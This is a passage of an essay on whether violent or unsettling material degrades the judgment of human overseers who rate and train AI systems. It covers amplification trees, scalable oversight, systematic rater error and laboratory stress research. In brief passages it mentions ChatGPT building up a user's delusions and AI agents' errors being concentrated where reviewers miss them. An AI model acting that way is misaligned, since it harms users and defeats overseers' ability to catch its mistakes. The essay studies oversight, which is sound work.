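# Distressing and Destabilizing Content as a Cause of Degraded Human Judgment

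## What is the worry, and what would have to be true for it to matter?

Companies that build AI systems pay people to read and judge what the systems write. These people are overseers, a term that covers anyone whose judgments are used to train, check or correct an AI system. Some of what overseers read is violent, frightening or deeply unsettling. The worry is that people judge less well when they have just read such material, or when they read it every day. Because their judgments shape the system, any mistakes would affect the people who use it.

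Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* describes how Rachel Sawyer took contract work for Google as a "generalist rater". She had expected to write, but *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) quotes a Guardian article reporting that she instead rated and moderated the output of Gemini, Google's AI model. At first she worked on summaries of meetings and chats, and occasionally had to flag violent or sexually explicit text for removal. Over time the extreme material became her whole job. "I was shocked that my job involved working with such distressing content," she said.

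On a day like that, a rater might read a detailed description of a killing, be shocked by it, and then have to decide whether Gemini should have produced it. Google needs her to judge that item correctly and the next one too, which may be a bland summary of a sales call. Nobody can tell from her shock alone how accurate she was on either.

### Why so much rests on human judgment

Some AI training needs no human opinion. In Go, for example, a computer can calculate the score. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei call a score like this an algorithmic training signal in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), and point out that most useful tasks lack one. No program can calculate how helpful a piece of advice is, so people demonstrate the task or judge attempts at it, and the system learns from them.

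This is still done on a large scale in late 2026. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, found from leaked internal documents that OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. Each contractor reads a user's prompt, summarizes what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques several replies. An instruction guide tells them to escalate tasks "with potential safety concerns", but a reviewer has to read a conversation before knowing that it needs escalating. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it uses human review too. A week later, Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that thousands of contractors were improving OpenAI's models and that several had lost their jobs for letting AI do the work. The firings suggest that whoever pays for the ratings wants human judgment in particular. Pulitzer Center's *Inside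 the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that searches millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing ones.

Alignment training, which is meant to make a system behave as people want, relies on human judgment for more than rating. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue in *AI alignment is a human problem* that this judgment is critical at every stage, from choosing the data to auditing the finished system. They name five bottlenecks in human supervision: biased and context-sensitive judgment, contested values, limited attention, weak reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and lack of expertise. Distress is not one of the five, but it would presumably do harm by making judgment more biased or context-sensitive, or by reducing attention.

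Some tasks are also too big for one person to judge. Christiano and his co-authors give the example of comparing two designs for a city's transit system, where a rater's quick judgment may be poor and real data on the outcome arrives only ten years later. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of correctly rewarding an AI system whose behavior people cannot efficiently judge. The usual strategy is to reduce a hard judgment to easier ones that people can be relied on to get right. Errors in the easy judgments then matter more, because the hard judgment depends on them.

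### How an amplification tree works

An amplification tree takes this strategy about as far as it will go. It starts from one real person, the exemplar, whose answers a model learns to imitate. The procedure runs roughly like this:

1. The exemplar answers questions that are easy enough to answer alone, and developers train a model on the answers.
2. The exemplar takes a harder question, breaks it into sub-questions, hands each to a copy of the model, reads what comes back and writes an overall answer.
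3. Developers train the model on those harder questions and answers. The model learns to produce in one go what the exemplar needed several helpers to produce.
4. The exemplar returns to step 2 with better helpers and takes on harder questions still.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) gives a compact definition of this. Let $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$ be the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to a model $M$. Imitative amplification repeatedly trains $M$ to imitate $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$. If $M_0$ imitates the human alone, then $M_1$ imitates the human helped by copies of $M_0$, $M_2$ imitates the human helped by copies of $M_1$, and so on. Expanding the definition gives a tree in which the human consults copies of the human, who consult further copies.

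*Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018), a post that Paul Christiano first published in 2016, describes the ideal end point of that approach. A man called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH", so the name is recursive, like the process. Readers of the post asked how the process ever stops. It goes on forever, with no work done, if each Hugh merely passes the question along, but it stops if every Hugh answers what he can and splits only the rest into smaller and smaller pieces.

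A small tree shows the parts. The top two layers and the question about a log line come from OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018). The other two questions at the bottom are illustrations.

```
Defend these servers and routers.
├── What attacks threaten the servers?
│   ├── Is this line in the log file suspicious?
│   └── Is this file, found on server 3, harmless?
├── What attacks threaten the routers?
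│   └── Is this change to the routing table normal?
└── How might the two kinds of attack interact?
```

Each line is a node, which is one copy or model of the exemplar working on one question. Suppose the file on server 3 is an extortion note, with photographs of a mutilated hostage and a threat against whoever opens it. The node that reads it only has to say whether the file is harmless. Its answer goes up to the node considering attacks on the servers, which may never see the file. The top node is one step further away. If the bottom node gets it wrong, a node above it has to notice the problem from a one-line reply.

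A node in a trained tree is a model, and distress can affect its answers in two ways even if it feels nothing. The exemplar may have been shaken while producing the training answers, in which case the model learns from a shaken person's work. Or the exemplar may have been calm throughout training, but the model, when given the photographs, predicts what that person would write after seeing them. If the photographs would have rattled the exemplar, a faithful imitation will reproduce the rattled answer.

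The 2018 experiments provide no direct evidence on any of this, because they replaced the human exemplar with a hand-coded algorithm, whose judgment distress can't impair. They also used only five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a graph. But one result is relevant to the worry. The algorithm had to supply only 6,000 to 24,000 decisions per problem, while direct training on correct answers needed tens of millions of examples. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need many more decisions, but still far fewer than the number of examples direct training would need. Needing so few decisions makes the method attractive, but it also means that a fairly small body of one person's judgments shapes everything the model does.

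Trees can also get very large. A commenter on the HCH post proposed one with ten levels, ten sub-questions per node and a day's thought at each node. paulfchristiano guessed, with some hedging, that such a tree could get from not knowing calculus to general relativity. It would have just over 1.1 billion nodes, so if one question in a million led to something disturbing, that would happen at about 1,100 of them.

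### Distressing, destabilizing and merely deceptive

Distressing content makes the person who sees it feel fear, disgust, horror or sadness. Footage of violence and the hostage photographs are clear examples.

Destabilizing content consists of ideas or arguments that unsettle a reader's beliefs, goals or sense of safety, and it may have no graphic detail. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, worked through more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and a man named Allan Brooks. Over about a month, the chatbot built up Brooks's belief that the world's fate was in his hands and that signals from his future self showed he could not die. The conversation contained no gore, but it affected Brooks considerably, and someone whose job is to check chatbots may have to read such a transcript closely enough to judge it. There is no sign that reading it unsettled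 Adler. The category also extends to information hazards, which are true ideas that harm whoever learns them, and to the argument that some questions could turn a node against its own task.

Deception and persuasion are different from distress and destabilization. A forged log entry that looks routine can fool a reviewer who is calm, rested and secure in her beliefs. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that when AI agents do safety research, training pressure will concentrate their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. That is a serious problem for oversight, but it doesn't depend on reviewers being distressed or destabilized. Persuasion is not always a fault, since a reviewer who changes her mind because of a good argument is doing her job.

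A rough way to tell whether the material fooled the reviewer or disturbed her is to ask whether she would still have made the mistake if it hadn't affected her mood or convictions. If she would have, it fooled her. Real material can do both. The extortion note, for example, might well contain a lie that works better on a frightened reader.

### Five conditions

For disturbing content to be a reason to redesign an oversight scheme, five things have to hold.

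1. **Such content arises in the work.** For raters like Sawyer it plainly does. For someone checking proofs or router settings it may almost never.
2. **It changes the overseer's state.** The change might be fear, preoccupation or, after long exposure, numbness. How long it lasts matters as much as how strong it is.
3. **The changed state makes answers worse.** This is easy to take for granted and hard to show, because it takes questions with known right answers. A frightened person might also read more carefully.
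4. **The errors survive the scheme's checks.** Second opinions, votes and the nodes higher up all exist to catch mistakes.
5. **Shielding prevents more error than it causes.** Shielding is any measure that reduces a reviewer's exposure or its effect. Blurring the photographs may spare the reviewer and also hide the detail that the answer depends on.

The problem is real if the first four conditions all hold. The condition on shielding determines only whether shielding is worthwhile, and it can fail even when the other four clearly hold.

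How much the effect matters also depends on how long it lasts and which items it affects. As a made-up example, suppose a reviewer gets 10% of items wrong, and one item in a thousand is disturbing and doubles her error rate on that item alone. Her overall error rate rises to 10.01%, a change too small to notice. If the effect lingers over the next fifty items, the overall rate rises to about 10.5%, which is small but measurable. An effect confined to the disturbing items can be harmless on average and still matter a great deal if those are the items where a mistake is dangerous.

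### Noise, bias and the reviewer's own health

Whether errors survive checking depends heavily on whether they are random or biased. Random errors have no pattern, with one reviewer too strict and the next too lenient, while biased errors lean the same way. If each reviewer independently errs 10% of the time on a yes-or-no question, a majority vote of three errs 2.8% of the time and a majority of eleven about 0.03%, so adding reviewers removes most of the error. But suppose a photograph pushes each reviewer toward the wrong answer, so that 60% of them give it. Adding reviewers then makes the result worse, because a vote of three is wrong about 65% of the time and a vote of eleven about 75%.

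*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from AISI, makes the same point in more general terms. It models the human as an oracle that returns a probability distribution over answers to each question. Sampling the oracle enough times lets a scheme overcome noise, but systematic error requires different questions. In the tree above, that could mean asking which program wrote the file on server 3 and when, without having anybody look at the file.

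The post's second difficulty is that assuming people are wrong on only a small fraction of questions offers limited reassurance, because the fraction depends on which questions are counted. An overseer who errs on 1% of an ordinary set of items might be wrong about every disturbing item and right about everything else. If a scheme kept producing disturbing items, that overseer would always be wrong. The problem is harder to escape when the overseers are copies of one person, because eleven copies of someone who flinches at a photograph don't provide eleven independent opinions.

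Bias also has many causes that don't involve distress. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues treat people's tendency to favor what they already believe as a challenge for scalable oversight, and evaluators can show that tendency when nothing has upset them. So a high number of mistakes on disturbing material is weak evidence by itself that the disturbing content caused them. Showing that it did requires comparing the same reviewers, or similar ones, on calm material of equal difficulty.

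Harm to reviewers and loss of accuracy can occur separately. Someone may sleep badly for months because of what she sees at work and still label it as well as before. A colleague may feel fine because the material no longer bothers him, and let through things he would once have stopped. Harm is reason enough to protect reviewers even if their accuracy is unaffected, but it is poor evidence about that accuracy. A survey that finds high rates of nightmares among moderators does not measure how well they judge content.

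Studies of distress and judgment usually report an effect size, written *d* or *g*. This is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. If scores follow a bell curve and *d* is 0.5, the average member of the higher group scores above about 69% of the lower group. A study may find a *d* of 0.8 on a distress questionnaire and a *d* near zero on a test of accuracy, in the same people on the same day.

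## How do stress and negative emotion affect reasoning and decisions?

Acute stress is the short-lived response of body and mind to an immediate threat or demand. Psychologists can produce it in a laboratory and then give people tests with known right answers, so their experiments are a good first source of evidence on whether upset people judge worse. But few of these experiments use disturbing material. In the Trier Social Stress Test, a standard method, volunteers give a speech and do mental arithmetic in front of stern judges. In the cold pressor test, they hold a hand in ice water. A rater who reads about a killing faces neither a stern audience nor physical pain, so the results apply to her only with some caution.

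### Noradrenaline, cortisol and the prefrontal cortex

The body responds to a stressor at two speeds. As Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues explain in *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting* (2024), the sympathetic nervous system quickly releases adrenaline and noradrenaline, which raise heart rate and alertness. A slower chain of signals runs from the brain to the adrenal glands, which release the hormone cortisol. *Time course of the physiological stress response to an acute stressor* found that cortisol peaked 25 minutes after the stressor began, by which time a rater may have moved on to much later items.

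Both chemicals affect the prefrontal cortex, the area behind the forehead that people rely on for planning and for working memory, the capacity to hold and use a small amount of information for a few seconds. Some cells there keep firing after a piece of information has gone from view, and that firing holds it in mind. Two reviews, *Neuromodulation of prefrontal cortex cognitive function in primates* and *Stress-induced cognitive dysfunction*, describe how noradrenaline acts on these cells:

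1. In an alert, unstressed person, noradrenaline is at a moderate level and binds mostly to alpha-2 receptors, which attract it strongly. They strengthen the connections between cells.
2. Under stress the brain releases much more of it, and the excess binds to alpha-1 receptors, which attract it less strongly.
3. The alpha-1 receptors start a chain of reactions that opens potassium channels in the cell. The cell stops firing, and working memory suffers.

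Working memory follows an inverted U as noradrenaline rises. A drowsy person has too little noradrenaline for good working memory and a terrified person has too much, so moderate stress could improve a bored rater's working memory. Dopamine has a similar effect.

Most of this evidence comes from animals. In monkeys and rodents, researchers have reversed the damage by blocking steps in the process that causes it. The evidence in people is more limited. *(Lack of) Effects of noradrenergic stimulation on human working memory performance* acknowledges that the most compelling evidence comes from animal studies, and it reports that the stimulation did not affect people's working memory performance.

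Cortisol's role is also unclear. *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas, 2016) compared experiments that stressed people with experiments that gave them cortisol as a drug. The drug had almost no overall effect on their thinking, even though a fairly small dose raises cortisol four or five times as much as stress does. After the drug, working memory got worse at first and better after about an hour, but after stress it got worse over time. Shields and colleagues suspect that inflammation, which stress also triggers and which peaks later than cortisol, explains some of the difference.

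### Worry as a rival explanation

A simpler possibility is that a shocked person keeps thinking about what shocked her, and those thoughts take up working memory she needs for the task. In *Self-Knowledge Dim-Out*, Reyes, Silva and colleagues (2015) offer two explanations for the effect they found. Stress might cause brooding thoughts, which people could perhaps notice and control, or cortisol might act directly on the prefrontal cortex, in which case willpower would not help.

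Which explanation is right matters because they differ on how long the impairment should last. If cortisol is the cause, the impairment should fade as cortisol returns to normal, which took about two hours after the speech in the volunteers Reyes and colleagues tested. Recurring thoughts could impair judgment for longer, since someone might think of a photograph again the next morning while working on a summary of a sales call.

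*Writing about a stressful experience can impair visual working memory* (2024) provides some evidence that thinking about a bad experience can impair visual working memory even when no threat is present. But the same paper notes that other ways of making people feel bad, including emotional stimuli and the threat of an electric shock, have not affected working memory in the way acute stress does. Feeling bad and being under acute stress overlap, but a disturbing image is an emotional stimulus, so experiments on acute stress may be a poor guide to how such images affect content reviewers.

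### How much does stress impair basic abilities?

Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas pooled 51 studies with 2,486 people to examine how stress affects three core executive functions: working memory, cognitive flexibility (switching between rules or ways of thinking) and inhibition. They split inhibition into cognitive inhibition (ignoring distractions) and response inhibition (holding back an automatic reaction). In the table, a negative number means that stress made performance worse. The examples from reviewing are illustrations.

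| Ability | What a reviewer might need it for | Pooled effect (*g*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Keeping a rule in mind while reading a long conversation | −0.197 | −0.330 to −0.064 |
| Cognitive flexibility | Switching from one set of rules to another | −0.300 | −0.577 to −0.023 |
| Cognitive inhibition | Ignoring a gruesome detail that has no bearing on the question | −0.208 | −0.379 to −0.035 |
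| Response inhibition | Resisting the urge to click "reject" at once | +0.296 | +0.018 to +0.573 |

These effects are small. The working-memory result is the best supported, with 34 studies and 1,353 people. The flexibility result comes from six studies with 280 people, and its interval runs from almost zero to more than half a standard deviation.

The loss of working memory occurred almost entirely in demanding tasks. It was 0.303 in tasks that pushed memory to its limits and 0.049, statistically indistinguishable from zero, in tasks that didn't. *Time course of the physiological stress response to an acute stressor* even found that memory for simple word lists improved straight after a stressor among people whose saliva showed a fast stress response. Stress may therefore not impair a rater who only has to say whether a picture contains blood, but it is more likely to impair one who is comparing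 two long replies against a complicated policy.

The timing of the loss is less certain. Geissler, Frings and Domes (2025), in *The effects of stress on working-memory-related prefrontal processing*, write that working memory suffers mainly in the first ten minutes after stress and again after more than 25 minutes. That fits the two speeds of the stress response quite well, but the improvement on word lists happened within those first ten minutes, so the kind of task probably matters as well as the timing.

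The most important detail in the meta-analysis for content review may be its grading of stressors from 0 (mildest) to 4, based on pain, social judgment and the risk of trauma. Watching stressful videos scored 0, as did having ice pressed to the forehead. The Trier test scored 3, and an hour as a mock prisoner of war scored 4. Each step up the scale added about 0.13 to the loss of working memory, so the three-step gap between a video and the Trier test amounts to about 0.39, or roughly twice the average effect. If the trend holds, watching a stressful video should reduce working memory little or not at all.

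That extrapolation is shaky because the trend compares studies that differ in other ways, and because the grade depends on the method, so a video of a beheading would score the same as a mildly upsetting one. Experiments that use film as the stressor are a better test. Still, the trend is a good reason not to apply the average effect to everyone who sees something unpleasant at work. Shields, Rivers and Ramey (2019) similarly complain that research on stress and attention has concentrated on relatively severe stressors, although most of the stressors people encounter are mild.

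The effects may also be larger in some reviewers. Neuroscience News' *Stress Hampers Emotional Regulation in Anxiety, Depression & BPD* describes a 2025 review which found that stress impairs working memory more easily in people with depression, including people whose symptoms are too mild for a diagnosis. The review gives no pooled effect because the studies varied too much. If reviewing distressing content makes someone depressed, though, the next shock might reduce her accuracy more than the first did.

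### Disputes about inhibition

The odd result in the table is the improvement in response inhibition, which critics soon disputed. Dang (2017), in a commentary also titled *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, argued that Shields and his co-authors had put many tests in the wrong category. The meta-analysis counted five studies as tests of cognitive inhibition, though they had asked people to repeat a list back in order, which most psychologists would call a memory test. Four others used a task in which people press a key for nearly every item and hold back for a rare one, which Dang thought was plainly a test of response inhibition. When he moved those four studies into that category, the improvement shrank to 0.06, with an interval from −0.17 to 0.29.

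Shields (2017), in *Response*, defended the categories. He pointed out that scores on the key-pressing task correlate with scores on tests of sustained attention, and that mistakes on it seem to come from mind wandering. But he agreed with Dang that the effect of stress on inhibition is still unsettled.

Roos and colleagues (2017) objected more broadly that the meta-analysis mixed tasks that don't belong together, that it included studies which never confirmed a rise in cortisol, and that stressors of different lengths make the timing results hard to interpret. Shields and Yonelinas (2018) responded with new calculations in *Balancing precision with inclusivity in meta-analyses*. Studies that had confirmed a rise in cortisol got about the same results as the rest. Dropping the study with the largest effect on response inhibition cut the improvement from 0.296 to 0.198, which was still statistically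 significant. Dropping every study that used the disputed Stroop task left only four studies, and the result narrowly missed significance.

This finding depends too much on how people sort a handful of studies to support a claim that stress makes reviewers less impulsive. Dang did, however, accept the working-memory result and refine it. Stress had almost no effect on repeating a list back, which suggests that it interferes more with working on information than with storing it.

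### Does stress make people take more risks?

Stress could lead an overseer to approve doubtful items or block harmless ones, depending on whether it makes them bolder or more cautious. Starcke and Brand (2016), in *Effects of stress on decisions under uncertainty*, combined 32 datasets with 1,829 people and found that stress slightly increased risk-taking (*d* = 0.17). The increase appeared mostly in tasks where taking risks is a disadvantage (*d* = 0.26), with almost none in the others (*d* = 0.01).

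Individual experiments have found conflicting effects of stress on risk-taking. *Acute stress alters individual risk taking in a time-dependent manner* found people less averse to risk just after a stressor, but *Making decisions immediately post-stress* (2025) found that they chose the risky option less often. In *Stress and risk*, Parslow and Rose (2022) list 16 earlier studies that found more risk-taking, less, or no change, and several that found different effects in different groups. Their own preregistered experiment, with 194 participants, found no change overall. It had a 90% chance of detecting an effect of *d* = 0.47 but could easily have missed one of 0.17, which would take more than a thousand participants to have an 80% chance of detecting.

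Parslow and Rose also show that random mistakes can make people look more cautious than they are. Suppose two people have the same preferences and both favor the gamble in most of a list of choices, but one of them sometimes clicks at random. Most of her mistakes will be choosing the safe option when she prefers the gamble, so she will look more cautious than the other person. Only two of the 16 earlier studies acknowledged this problem. It also affects measurements of whether distressed raters have become stricter, because a rater who normally approves most items will reject more of them if she makes more random mistakes.

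Stress has shown no clear effect on delay discounting, which is the preference for a small reward now over a bigger one later. An earlier meta-analysis had linked stress to impatience, but it included many surveys in which people reported how stressed their lives were. Forbes and colleagues pooled 11 studies, all of them experiments that put people under stress. They found a difference of −0.18, slightly toward patience, with an interval from −0.57 to 0.20. That interval is too wide to rule out a moderate effect, so this is weak evidence that stress does nothing.

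Robinson, Bond and Roiser (2015), in *The impact of threat of shock on the framing effect*, made people anxious without having anyone judge them, which is closer to a rater's situation. Volunteers chose between keeping part of a sum of money and gambling for all of it. They gambled 37% of the time when the sure option was worded as "keep" some of the money and 54% when it was worded as "lose" the rest. In some blocks, they could receive an unpleasant shock at any moment. This threat raised their anxiety from about 2 to 6 out of 10, but the wording swayed the 83 volunteers no more than it did without the threat. They did choose faster under threat when the sure option was worded as "keep". In a smaller test with 36 people, the threat had no effect on delay discounting.

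### An experiment in which stress helped

In *Exposure to acute stress enhances decision-making competence*, Shields, Lam and colleagues (2016) put 61 students through a group version of the Trier test while 58 others did a calm equivalent. About 15 minutes later, everyone took a test of decision-making competence. It measures, for example, whether people answer a question the same way when it highlights benefits as when it highlights drawbacks, and how accurately they judge their own knowledge. The stressed students scored 0.41 standard deviations higher.

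The authors suggest that a bad mood makes people think more analytically, and they cite earlier work that supports this. But this is only one experiment, and the interval runs from 0.03 to 0.79, so the true benefit might be tiny. The result is also hard to reconcile with Robinson and colleagues' finding that anxiety did not change susceptibility to framing, although they used a different stressor, and resistance to framing is only one of the skills the competence test covers.

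Stress also made the students' scores more spread out, which may matter more for oversight than the change in the average. The average rose considerably, but if scores follow bell curves with the estimated averages and spreads, about 9.6% of the stressed students scored below the level that separated the weakest 10% of the calm students from the rest. The share of poor decision-makers was therefore about the same in both groups. An employer with a hundred raters might be happy with the higher average, but a scheme that copies one person's judgment has to find out how that person reacts to stress.

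Stress may lead to mistakes mainly when combined with time pressure, and a rater with a quota to meet faces both. Doroc, Yadav and Murawski (2025) gave 42 students problems with objectively right answers, some much harder than others, under stress and in calm conditions. Their paper's title, *Acute stress impairs decision-making at varying levels of decision complexity*, makes a stronger claim than their article for general readers, Pursuit's *Stressed and rushed?*. There they write that stress alone did little or nothing to the quality of decisions until they combined it with time pressure.

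### Reasoning about emotional material

Many of the tests have used neutral material, such as numbers, lotteries and word lists, though some of the pooled studies included emotional items such as angry faces. A rater who has just read about a killing also has to reason about the killing. The psychologist Isabelle Blanchette has studied this kind of reasoning with logic problems, in which people decide whether a conclusion follows from some premises. For example, someone might be told that all the men in a photograph are hostages and that some hostages are injured, then be asked whether it follows that some of the men in the photograph are injured. It doesn't follow, because the injured hostages may all be somewhere else, but a reader upset by the photograph might well accept the conclusion.

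Blanchette and Richards (2004), in *Reasoning About Emotional and Neutral Materials*, found that people gave fewer logically correct answers when the content was emotional. The same happened with neutral words that the researchers had made emotional by pairing them with emotional pictures, so unfamiliar or difficult subject matter can't be the whole explanation.

Emotion can also accompany better reasoning. For *Reasoning About Emotional Contents Following Shocking Terrorist Attacks* (2007), Blanchette and her colleagues gave logic problems to people in London, Manchester and London, Ontario, after the London bombings of July 2005. The people closest to the attacks were the most emotional about them, and they reasoned more accurately about emotional material than people farther away. The researchers couldn't randomly assign people to live through a bombing, so other differences between the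 cities might account for this. One plausible explanation is that Londoners thought harder about the subject because it mattered to them.

If that is right, fear caused by the item a reviewer is judging may do less harm than fear left over from the previous item. Horror at a threat gives the reviewer a reason to read it closely, but it doesn't help her judge the sales call that comes next.

### Knowing when one is right

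Stress might also impair metacognition, a person's sense of when to trust their own judgment, without reducing accuracy. Reyes and colleagues put 120 students through the Trier test, measured their cortisol, and picked three groups of nine with high, medium or low cortisol responses. A year later, these 27 people did a visual task in which they saw two brief displays, said which one contained a patch with stronger contrast, and marked how sure they were. Halfway through, the experimenter walked in and told them there was a problem with their responses.

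Each group was right around 83% of the time, partly because the researchers had adjusted the difficulty for each person. The groups were also equally confident on average, but confidence was a poorer guide to which answers were right in the group with high cortisol responses. Reyes and colleagues measured, in effect, the probability that a person was more confident in one of her right answers than in one of her wrong ones. A value of 0.5 would mean that her confidence did not help tell right answers from wrong ones. The value was 0.78 in the low group, 0.73 in the medium group and 0.68 in the high group.

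The paper attributes this effect to stress, but the experiment can't quite establish that. It compared people who react strongly to stress with people who don't, and self-reported anxiety rose by about the same amount in all three groups. People with strong cortisol responses might also have weaker metacognition when calm. There is some evidence in the other direction, because the competence test on which stressed students did better also covers knowing one's own limits.

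The question is worth testing in a larger experiment, because many review systems rely on people to flag the items they are unsure about. If distress made reviewers worse at noticing when they were unsure, their overall accuracy could look normal while their mistakes went unflagged.

### From effect size to mistakes

Someone who runs a review team wants to know how many more mistakes to expect, and an effect of 0.2 standard deviations doesn't tell her. A rough conversion is possible. Imagine that every answer has a hidden quality score, that these scores follow a bell curve, and that an answer is wrong when its score falls below a cutoff. If 10% of answers are wrong, the cutoff is 1.28 standard deviations below the average. Now let stress lower every score by *d* standard deviations. The new error rate is

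$$\Phi(-1.28 + d)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. A shift of 0.2, about the size of the working-memory effect, gives $\Phi(-1.08)$, or about 14% wrong. A shift of 0.26, the larger figure from Starcke and Brand, gives about 15%. The interval around the working-memory effect corresponds to anything from 11% to 17%. The starting point matters as well: with the same shift of 0.2, an error rate of 1% becomes 1.7%, and one of 30% becomes 37%.

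The conversion depends on some assumptions that are probably wrong:

- **A worse score on a laboratory test means equally worse judgment.** The summary in Pursuit points out that people can make up for a weakness in one ability with another, for example by paying closer attention when their memory is poor. The figure of 0.26 needs a further leap, because it measures risk-taking, and not every risk is a mistake.
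- **Stress shifts all answers by the same amount.** In the competence experiment it also widened the spread between people, which would produce more very bad answers than a plain shift does.
- **Single answers vary as much as people's test scores do.** They usually vary more, because a test score averages over many answers and luck partly cancels out. If single answers varied twice as much, a *d* of 0.2 would shift them by only 0.1, and the error rate would rise from 10% to about 12%.

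A reviewer who normally gets 100 out of 1,000 items wrong might get 120 to 140 wrong under the kind of stress a hostile interview panel produces.

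## Does a brief look at graphic material impair judgment straight afterwards?

Violent footage resembles what content reviewers see much more than a stern interview panel does, and researchers have used it in experiments since the 1960s. In the trauma film paradigm, healthy volunteers watch disturbing footage and researchers measure their reactions. *Intrusive Memories of Trauma in the Laboratory* credits Horowitz and Lazarus with pioneering the method.

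### What the trauma film paradigm measures

Gvozdanovic, Seifritz and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental trauma rapidly modifies functional connectivity*, used it in a fairly typical way. In a brain scanner, 37 women watched 14 minutes of the French film *Irreversible*, including a rape and a beating, while 36 others watched neutral scenes with the same characters. The women rated their mood before and after the film, then kept a diary of every intrusion (an unwanted, involuntary memory of the film) for a week.

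Most volunteers in such studies have at least one intrusion. *Mental Imagery and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder* gives an average of about five or six in the week after the film, across 16 studies with 458 people. The reactions resemble symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder, but Gvozdanovic and colleagues write that they last only hours or days and decline within a week.

The initial distress can also be fairly mild. Sharma, Spearing and colleagues (2024), in *Distress reactions and susceptibility to misinformation for an analogue trauma event*, showed 243 people online a film of a fatal car crash in which a passenger audibly breaks her neck. Negative mood rose from 13.4 to 17.8 on a scale from 10 to 50. A separate distress score averaged 3.6 out of 12 shortly after the film and 1.8 a week later. The later score covered the whole week, so most people were probably less distressed than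 that by the end of it.

Psychologists developed the method to study how traumatic memories form and who is prone to them, and to test ways of reducing intrusions, such as computer games. They rarely give volunteers an unrelated task with right answers afterwards, although an employer of reviewers would want to know how people perform on one. *Mechanisms through which sleep influences intrusive memories* (Ogden, Jobson and Drummond, 2026) describes a partial exception, in which the researchers planned to test the sustained attention of 114 people after a film and again on each of the next five days. Because the study is about sleep, everyone watches a distressing film. The results can show whether people concentrate worse on days with more intrusions, but without a neutral film for comparison they can't show how much the footage itself reduced attention.

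### An 82-second film with a huge effect

*Influence of aversive visual stimulation on attention, working memory, and anxiety* (Giron and de Almeida, 2010) reports a Brazilian experiment with 366 university students, and the results look alarming. One group watched 82 seconds of footage of a hit-and-run accident, another watched a neutral film of the same length showing a man running along a deserted road, and a third watched nothing. All three groups then took tests of anxiety, attention and memory.

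| Average score | No film (128 people) | Neutral film (114) | Hit-and-run film (124) | Gap between the two films, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 42.4 | 42.7 | 52.7 | 1.1 higher |
| Attention | 93.8 | 91.2 | 74.3 | 1.3 lower |
| Memory | 38.3 | 37.4 | 28.2 | 1.3 lower |

A gap of 1.3 standard deviations is more than six times the average effect of laboratory stress on working memory. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student who saw the accident did worse than about 90% of those who saw the runner. By the rough conversion used earlier for stress, a reviewer who normally gets 10% of items wrong would get about half of them wrong, which is no better than chance on yes-or-no questions. Such a large effect from a minute and a half of footage is hard to believe, because it would mean that drivers who passed a real accident were unfit for work when they arrived.

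Differences between classes could also help explain the result, because Giron and de Almeida assigned whole classes of about 25 students to films in sequence, rather than assigning individuals at random. Students in a class share a department, a timetable and perhaps a level of ability, so each film group contained only about five independent units. This makes the result less certain, but probably doesn't account for it. If a tenth of the variation in scores lay between classes, each class would carry about as much information as seven independent students, and each group about as much as 35. A gap of 1.3 standard deviations would still be very unlikely to arise by chance.

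The students' expectations may be a bigger problem. The researchers told each class the purpose of the study before starting. Students who knew it was about upsetting films and concentration, and had just watched an upsetting film, could have expected to do badly or tried less hard.

The tests took 45 minutes, including 30 minutes on memory, so any real impairment must have lasted much longer than the film. The researchers don't know how much longer, and they recommend measuring this in later studies.

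### More violent films, smaller effects

If watching an accident really had such a large effect, extreme violence should have one at least as large. In *The effect of moderate acute psychological stress on working memory-related neural activity*, Qin and colleagues (2012) showed volunteers scenes from *Irreversible* and told them to imagine that they were eyewitnesses. Between two of the clips, 41 men did a working-memory task in a brain scanner. They watched a series of digits and pressed a button whenever a digit matched the one two places earlier. Each man also did the task between neutral clips from another French film, so the researchers could compare him with himself.

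The violent clips raised the men's heart rates and worsened their moods, but Qin and colleagues report no overall effect on accuracy. They found instead that the effect varied with a gene for an enzyme that breaks down noradrenaline and dopamine. Men with two copies of the gene's less active version, who presumably have more of both chemicals to start with, did relatively worse after the violent clips, and the other men did relatively better. This fits the inverted U described earlier.

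The evidence for that explanation comes from very few people. After exclusions, 15 men had two copies of the less active version and 24 did not. Only seven men in the whole sample had two copies of the more active one. The interaction was only just statistically significant (*p* < 0.04), and the follow-up tests compared the two groups with each other rather than each group with its own calm performance. These results don't justify employers screening reviewers for this gene.

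An earlier experiment by Qin's group, with 27 women, found that similar clips reduced activity in part of the prefrontal cortex. The 2012 paper cites that result only as a change in brain activity. Less activity doesn't necessarily mean more mistakes, and other imaging studies have found more activity in the same area under stress.

Roy, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Modulating prefrontal cortex activity to alleviate stress-induced working memory deficits*, used the same two films with 78 men and a harder version of the task. The men had to spot letters that matched the letter shown two, three or four places earlier. They started about 20 minutes after the first clip began, when the stress response should have been near its peak. During the task, some received weak electrical brain stimulation and the rest received a sham version.

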